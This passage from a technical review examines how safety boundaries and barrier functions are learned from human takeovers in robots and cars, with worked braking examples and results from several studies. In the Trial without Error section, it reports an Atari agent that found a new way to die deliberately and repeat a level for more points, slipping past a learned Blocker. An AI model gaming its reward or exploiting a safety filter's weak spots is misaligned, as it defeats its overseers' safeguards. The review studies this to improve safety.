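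To test the effect of delay by itself, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot, using equal amounts of data from supervisors with low, average and high thresholds for taking over. A program acted as the supervisor because people can't control the humanoid well enough. The average reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, while the rate at which runs ended early roughly tripled. This is the study's clearest evidence that late takeovers produce worse training data. But "delay" here means a greater tolerance for error, so the result doesn't show what a slow reaction alone would do.

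With the high-delay data, Learning from Delayed Interventions reached a reward of 3,863, recovering about three fifths of the lost reward. A method that learned from an equal number of comparisons between recordings reached 3,739, a difference well within the noise. If someone can answer questions afterward, asking about lateness may be no better than asking which of two recordings looks worse, at least for training a policy.

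The ratings could help find the true edge of the safe set, though the study didn't explore this use. Levels 3 and 4 describe how close the robot was to failure, so an engineer could look for the edge between successful rescues at level 3 and level-4 crashes that happened despite full braking. Level 2 would be much less useful, because it groups a car about to crash with one that missed a chance to overtake.

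### Takeovers that come too early

Each of these corrections either assigns blame to moments before the takeover or ranks takeovers by how late they were, and none can detect a takeover that came too soon. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied both late and early takeovers with simulated robot arms. The robot decides when to ask for help and a program acts as the expert, so the results are about how timing affects learning, not how people choose when to take over.

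For one task, opening a drawer and handling an object in an unfamiliar position, the researchers fixed the moment of takeover in advance and kept the amount of expert data the same. The robot's success rate after training was 42 percent when the expert took over immediately and 78 percent when the expert waited until step 80. An expert who takes over immediately spends much of the time opening the drawer, which the robot can already do, and has less time to demonstrate the grasp that it has to learn.

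Waiting too long also hurt performance. The researchers simulated a human supervisor with a rule that triggered a takeover only after a failure. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot policy, these late demonstrations led to a lower success rate than the same amount of data from an expert who performed the task from the beginning.

The system adjusts when it requests help based on the expert's first few actions after each takeover. If the expert starts by undoing what the robot has just done, the system requests help earlier next time. If the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the system requests help later. Zhao and colleagues found that this adjustment improved success on both tasks they tested.

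The same comparison could help decide which takeover labels to move earlier in time. A driver who takes the wheel and at once swerves back into the lane was probably late, so moving the label earlier makes sense. A driver who takes over 200 m before roadworks and then drives exactly as the system had planned was early, so moving the label even earlier would make it worse. The engineer needs only the driver's first actions and the actions the software would have chosen in the same states.

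Like a replay, this comparison tells us about the software, not the true edge of the safe set. An engineer who kept postponing takeovers as long as the driver and the software agreed would learn only where the two start to differ.

### Good policies with misplaced boundaries

A method can teach a robot to behave well while putting the boundary in the wrong place. In Expert Intervention Learning, the robot picks the action with the lowest Q(s, a). Suppose someone adds an amount f(s) to the cost of every action in state s:

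Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + f(s).

The lowest-cost action in each state stays the same, so the robot behaves exactly as before and receives the same score in every test. But the states whose cost exceeds B may be completely different. With a suitable f, the boundary could move from 25 m to 60 m from the truck without changing a single action. Spencer and colleagues say that the precise value of B is irrelevant for their purposes, which is correct for choosing actions. But a safety filter that starts braking at the boundary would then brake 60 m from the truck instead of 25 m.

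Several of these studies could have checked the learned boundary as well as the policy. Spencer and colleagues gave their simulated supervisor a known cost function and threshold, so they could have compared the states it objected to with the states the robot learned to classify as bad. Instead, they measured how much worse the robot's actions were than the supervisor's. Pronovost and colleagues also knew exactly when their supervisor's criterion was met and how many steps late it acted, but they reported success rates. A researcher could repeat that experiment with a simulated car of known braking ability and measure, in meters, how far each correction moves the learned boundary toward the supervisor's line and how far that line is from the true edge.

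## Safety boundaries fitted to takeovers and checked against known danger

A safety filter needs a boundary, which an engineer can fit to a log of labeled states. The fitting method determines how errors in the labels become errors in the boundary's position. Only a few experiments have compared a boundary learned from human interventions with dangers that the researchers knew in advance.

### Three conditions on a barrier function

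Robey and colleagues start from an expert's safe trajectories and a known model of how the machine moves. They look for a control barrier function h that meets three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ γ_safe at the safe states the expert visited.
- h(x) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the states taken as unsafe.
- dh/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ γ_dyn at the states the expert visited, where dh/dt is calculated from the control the expert used there.

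The three γs are small positive margins, included so that h also behaves correctly between samples. Robey and colleagues proved that it does if the samples are dense enough given how steep h is. They exempt safe samples close to unsafe ones from the first condition, because h needs room to fall from positive to negative. The third condition requires the expert's own control to satisfy the rate condition.

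An expert who never fails provides no unsafe samples, so Robey and colleagues surround the region the expert visited with a thin layer and treat samples from that layer as unsafe. The expert avoided the states in the layer, but nobody has shown that they are dangerous.

In one of their experiments, people steered two simulated aircraft past each other through a web page. The unsafe samples came from states in which the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the permitted minimum distance, and the safe samples from states in which they were 3 to 5 times that distance apart. The resulting barrier function kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested. But the human flights only showed how to move away from danger. The researchers determined where the danger was from the minimum distance, which they already knew.

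Takeovers could supply the missing samples. An engineer would label takeover states as unsafe and earlier states, when the driver did not intervene, as safe. Any error in where people take over would then directly affect the second condition.

### What a shifted label does to the filter

Suppose for now that the driver who trusts only 4 m/s² of the car's 8 m/s² of braking reacts instantly. This driver takes over at a distance of v²/8 from the truck, or 50 m at 20 m/s, so the unsafe labels begin 25 m inside the safe set. The function h = d − v²/8 fits these labels. Under full braking it rises by v meters per second, so it easily passes the rate condition. That condition tests only whether the car can stay behind a boundary, so a boundary can pass even if it is much too cautious.

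With this shift, the filter permits a speed 29 percent lower than the brakes could handle at any given distance from the truck. With α(h) = h, it starts to slow a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s when the car is 70 m from the truck instead of 45 m.

Yang and Sibai tested a later version of Robey and colleagues' method, which treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, on a simulated robot that had to pass a round obstacle. The robot never collided, but it reached its goal in only 9.8 percent of runs, compared with 86.2 percent for a barrier function trained on true labels.

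The rate condition can even penalize the true boundary of the safe set. Suppose the driver takes over at 50 m and brakes at a steady 4 m/s², stopping just at the truck. Along this path, the true safety value, d − v²/16, equals v²/16 and falls by v/2 meters per second. With α(h) = h, this value violates the rate condition at every sample below 8 m/s, because the driver is braking too gently. The overcautious function stays constant along the same path and passes the condition if γ_dyn is zero.

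Labels that are too close to the truck are more dangerous. Suppose a distracted driver takes over at 15 m and 20 m/s. The states between 15 and 25 m count as safe because the driver left the system alone there, although a crash was already inevitable. With dense enough samples, no function can meet all three conditions. The engineer learns that something is wrong but not which label is at fault. Robey and colleagues also use a version for neural networks that only penalizes violations, so it always returns an answer. When labels contradict each other, that answer depends partly on the weights the engineer gives to the three conditions.

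Sparse samples can hide the contradiction. At ten samples per second, a car holding a steady 20 m/s is recorded once every 2 m. The function h = d − 16 is −1 at the takeover, 15 m from the truck, and +1 at the previous sample, 17 m away. It falls by 20 m per second, exactly what α(h) = 20h allows at 17 m. If γ_safe and γ_unsafe are 1 and γ_dyn is zero, the function passes at every sample, yet a car that starts braking at the 16 m boundary hits the truck at 12 m/s. The function would fail Robey and colleagues' density requirement, so an engineer who skips that check loses the guarantee.

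An engineer who knows the true boundary of the safe set can accommodate a driver's caution without changing the labels. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) keep the safe set fixed and learn only how the filter responds. Their operator flies a drone with a controller that pushes back near obstacles, then replays the flight and marks, at a few moments, the force they would have preferred. An algorithm adjusts two gains to match these preferences, one for the remaining clearance and one for the speed of approach.

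For the car, changing α(h) from h to 0.8h makes the filter start braking at 50 m from 20 m/s, as the cautious driver wants, while the edge stays at 25 m. The match holds only at that speed. At 10 m/s the filter would start braking at 18.75 m, but this driver's boundary is at 12.5 m.

### Counting the stopping distance twice

Suppose the takeovers do mark the true edge of the safe set, but the engineer labels them as failures, like contact with the truck. The engineer then calculates which states let the car avoid these "failures." Depending on what each label contains, this can add a second stopping distance to the one the drivers already allowed for.

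If the labels include speed as well as distance and mark the edge exactly, the calculation returns the boundary the engineer started with. From any state inside the safe set, some control avoids contact forever. That control also keeps the car out of the labeled region, because contact would be inevitable from there.

Qadri and colleagues make the same argument about demonstrations. They prove that the best way to avoid the failure set is also the best way to avoid every state from which failure is inevitable. Safe demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two sets, so treating the learned set as a map of the obstacles can be the same mistake as with takeovers.

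The second margin appears when the label omits the car's speed. If the engineer keeps only "takeover at 25 m," 25 m becomes a fixed boundary, and a car at 20 m/s needs another 25 m to stop before reaching it. The filter in the first truck example braked at 65 m because it kept the 40 m and dropped the 20 m/s. A classifier trained on single camera images could easily make the same mistake, because one image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Methods that penalize a robot for reaching a takeover state also count the stopping distance twice, but only if the learned value can't distinguish a fast approach from a slow one.

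The table shows both calculations for the driver who trusts braking of 4 m/s² and reacts 1 s late. In both, the engineer also counts contact as a failure and uses the car's real braking of 8 m/s².

| Speed (m/s) | True edge (m) | Recorded takeover (m) | Boundary from speed and distance (m) | Boundary from distance alone (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
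| 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 138.75 |

With speed included, the calculation corrects the dangerous label at 10 m/s, because a car 2.5 m from the truck can't stop. At 20 m/s, the label stays 5 m too far from the truck. Calculating a safe set can only add states to the unsafe region, so it can correct only labels that mark danger too late. The correction also requires knowing how well the car brakes, so it is useful mainly when takeovers are the only source of information about part of the failure set, as with tailgating.

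Qadri and colleagues also warn against moving a learned constraint to another machine, because the constraint depends on the machine it was learned on. On a dry road, a car at 20 m/s must start to brake at least 25 m from the truck. If it waits until 25 m on a wet road that halves its braking, it hits the truck at 14 m/s. A constraint learned on the wet road is safe on the dry one, but it stays at 50 m even if the engineer repeats the calculation with the stronger dry-road braking.

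*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* avoids counting twice by labeling only visible failures. A person marks camera images in which the contents of the bag have already spilled. The algorithm then computes which earlier states lead to a spill, so nobody has to judge whether the robot could still recover.

Yes-or-no labels cause another problem, which takeover labels would share. A classifier trained on them jumps abruptly from safe to failed, and the safety value calculated from it can be nearly flat until the last moment, which gives little warning to a filter that relies on gradual changes. The paper's method penalizes steep changes in the classifier and trains the safety value on the robot's ordinary actions as well as its cautious ones. A real robot arm completed its task safely 80 percent of the time with this method, compared with 38 percent with a filter that switches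 abruptly to a fallback policy.

### A threshold on the learner's doubt

HG-DAgger, the baseline that learns only from what people do after taking over, also produces a safety boundary. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, trained several neural networks to copy the same human driver and used their disagreement as a measure of risk. If C is the covariance matrix of the networks' steering and speed commands, the "doubt" is

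doubt = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

the length of the vector of variances. The computer recorded the doubt at every takeover. The safety threshold is the average over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the driving policy was closest to its final form. All states with doubt at or below the threshold make up the estimated safe region.

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues ran the trained policy in simulation from starting states inside and outside this region. It had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when it started inside, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started outside, or about 12 and 20 times as many. Road departures also lasted less than half as long when the car had started inside the region.

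Part of this contrast may come from where the car started. The starting positions spanned 12 m from side to side, but the road was 6 m wide. If most of the off-road starts fell outside the estimated region, the comparison partly measured whether the car started on the road. Recognizing an off-road start is useful, but it doesn't require a precise boundary.

In a second check, Kelly and colleagues compared the region with a map of 40 random arrangements of parked cars. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one for separating free road from obstacles and ground beside the road. They acknowledge that a collision is inevitable from some points on free road, so the map shows the failure set rather than the true edge of the safe set.

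Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is to the networks. It tends to rise near danger because human drivers avoid dangerous states, which leaves few examples of them in the training data. Kelly and colleagues give this as one reason to expect the policy to perform poorly where doubt is high. But an empty road with unusual lane widths may also produce high doubt, even with no danger nearby. And if all the networks have learned the same mistake, such as ignoring a truck parked across the road, their doubt will be low just before a crash.

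The threshold also changes with training. Each takeover adds examples of how to recover from that kind of state, which should lower the doubt there. Ten more hours of training could move the threshold and the region even if the car, the road and the driver's boundary stayed the same. The region is therefore useful for deciding when to trust a particular policy, but a state outside it may be easy for a human driver to handle and so lie well inside the safe set.

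Setting the threshold at the mean of the recorded doubts has the same weakness as setting a filter at a driver's average boundary. If the doubts are spread evenly around their mean, the finished region permits half of the takeover states used to compute the threshold. A lower threshold would exclude more of those states but also more of the road the policy can handle.

### Blocking actions before they cause harm

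In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person spend about four and a half hours watching a program learn to play an Atari game and blocking any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe." A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over supervision. The researchers chose its threshold to miss as few dangerous actions as possible.

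The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low cut-off, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the program can learn the game. The final cut-off therefore depends on how much blocking still allows the program to learn. That is a sensible way to set a filter, but it doesn't estimate where a catastrophe becomes inevitable.

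In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred after the Blocker took over. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame without supervision to 0.0001, but deaths continued.

The remaining deaths occurred because dying at the right moment let the program repeat the first level and score more points. An earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen few examples like this. When crossing a boundary earns more reward, training will push a policy toward the boundary's weak spots, so accuracy on recorded takeovers can overstate how well the boundary will work once a filter uses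 it.

Labeling errors made the problem much worse. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This result supports checking labels, although it comes from a single game.

These games were also unusually easy for a human to supervise. Saunders and colleagues slowed them down during supervision and chose catastrophes that the player could avoid at the last moment. The true edge of the safe set was therefore right next to the failure set, and reaction time hardly mattered. Neither condition holds when a car approaches a truck at 20 m/s.

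The cost in human time rises steeply when danger is rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one attempted catastrophe every 166 frames, collecting 120 examples would take a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. Supervisors of a good driving system face the same difficulty, because the states that would locate the edge of the safe set hardly ever occur.

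### Corrections that rule boundaries out

The noisy-threshold model makes a boundary less likely when a takeover disagrees with it, but never rules it out. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use each human correction to discard some boundaries for good. Their robot plans its next movements subject to a safety constraint g_θ(ξ) ≤ 0, where ξ is the plan and θ is a list of unknown weights on features that the engineer chose. The robot's computer keeps the set of all weights that are still possible. The method combines the cost of the task, J, with a safety penalty:

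B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ)).

The penalty grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary. When a person nudges the robot, the method keeps only the weights for which the current plan is still safe (g_θ(ξ) < 0) and the nudge points in a direction that lowers B. Each condition cuts the set of possible weights along a flat surface. The robot then uses the weights at the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. With r unknown weights, each nudge removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

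In a simulated pendulum task with two unknown weights, the method needed about 12 corrections, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

The cutting method also handled early corrections well. Xie and colleagues compared it with a maximum-likelihood method that assumes people act near their boundary. When simulated corrections came from farther away, the maximum-likelihood method became inaccurate, while the cutting method stayed accurate. An early correction is consistent with the plan still being safe, so it does no harm even if it reveals little. However, the simulated corrections always satisfied the cutting method's assumptions, which real corrections do not always do.

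A late correction violates the first requirement. Suppose a driver's boundary is 50 m from the truck at 20 m/s. In 19 takeovers, the driver acts at 55 m on average and never closer than 51 m. If every takeover comes before the boundary, the boundary must be at 51 m or less, which is close to the true value. The driver then looks at a phone and takes over at 30 m. Under the same assumption, the boundary must now be at 30 m or less. This rules out the correct value of 50 m, and no later takeover can restore it. A simple average is slightly wrong from the start, because it treats the driver's early takeovers as centered on the boundary, but the late takeover moves it only from 55 to 53.75 m.

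When Xie and colleagues tested the method on people, mistakes caused some trials to fail. Fifteen participants taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm to reach through a slot, and about 89 percent of trials succeeded in each game. With a real arm that poured water, 84 percent succeeded. Xie and colleagues name wrong cuts as the main reason for failure. For example, one participant pushed the drone up when it needed to go down and could not correct its path afterwards.

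In their theory, each cut is based on the average of several corrections, which should reduce the effect of individual mistakes. They also suggest loosening the requirement on B slightly, or using statistics to discard suspicious corrections before cutting, but leave both ideas for future work. Loosening the requirement on B wouldn't help with the late driver, whose takeover violates the other requirement.

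The method has an alarm for cases where no weights in the initial set fit the person. It checks whether the final estimate lies close to the border of that set. But a wrong cut through the middle of the set creates a new border, and the estimate may settle there without triggering the alarm.

The researchers also knew where the gate was in the drone game, so they could compare the learned boundary directly with a known danger. Averaged over participants, the learned boundary resembled the gate only along its top edge. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept drifting upward and participants made most of their corrections near the top edge. The bottom edge was just as solid, but hardly anyone had a reason to correct the drone near it.

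### Inferred labels against true ones

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a barrier function on real takeovers and measured the distance from its boundary to a known true edge. McPherson and colleagues had both takeovers and a known edge in 2018, but they used the edge to decide which participants to keep. Suitable data are also scarce. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports finding no robot-manipulation dataset with enough information to label individual frames reliably as safe or unsafe. The paper instead uses a new dataset, made by letting a robot policy run without human intervention, and 88.6 percent of the runs contained a safety violation.

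*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) comes close in another way, by training barrier functions on a fixed dataset that can include manual control and spreading a small number of safety labels to the unlabeled states. Those labels are given at the start, so the method doesn't have to infer what a human intervention means.

Yang and Sibai provide the closest test of replacing true labels with inferred ones. They learned a constraint from safe demonstrations and used it to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe. They then trained one barrier function on these labels and another on labels from a reference barrier function. Automated controllers provided the demonstrations, so the test leaves out human latency, discomfort and distraction.

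| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, reference labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The inferred labels worked almost as well as the reference labels in the three simpler tasks. For the quadrotor, a small aircraft with a six-dimensional state, they led to more than ten times as many collisions. Some of that gap came from a shortcut Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3 percent, still about six times the rate with reference labels.

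For the car and the quadrotor, the reference was a neural network trained by an earlier method, and the experts' demonstrations came from a filter that used the same network. The comparison therefore measures how well the inferred labels recover the boundary the experts followed, which may differ from the true boundary.

Yang and Sibai also had to choose the level δ at which the learned constraint classifies a state as unsafe. They used values from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the task, and found that a poor choice could noticeably worsen the results. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. This takes only a few extra runs in a simulator, because every collision is recorded. With takeovers from real roads, the engineer would need replays or similar evidence to choose δ.
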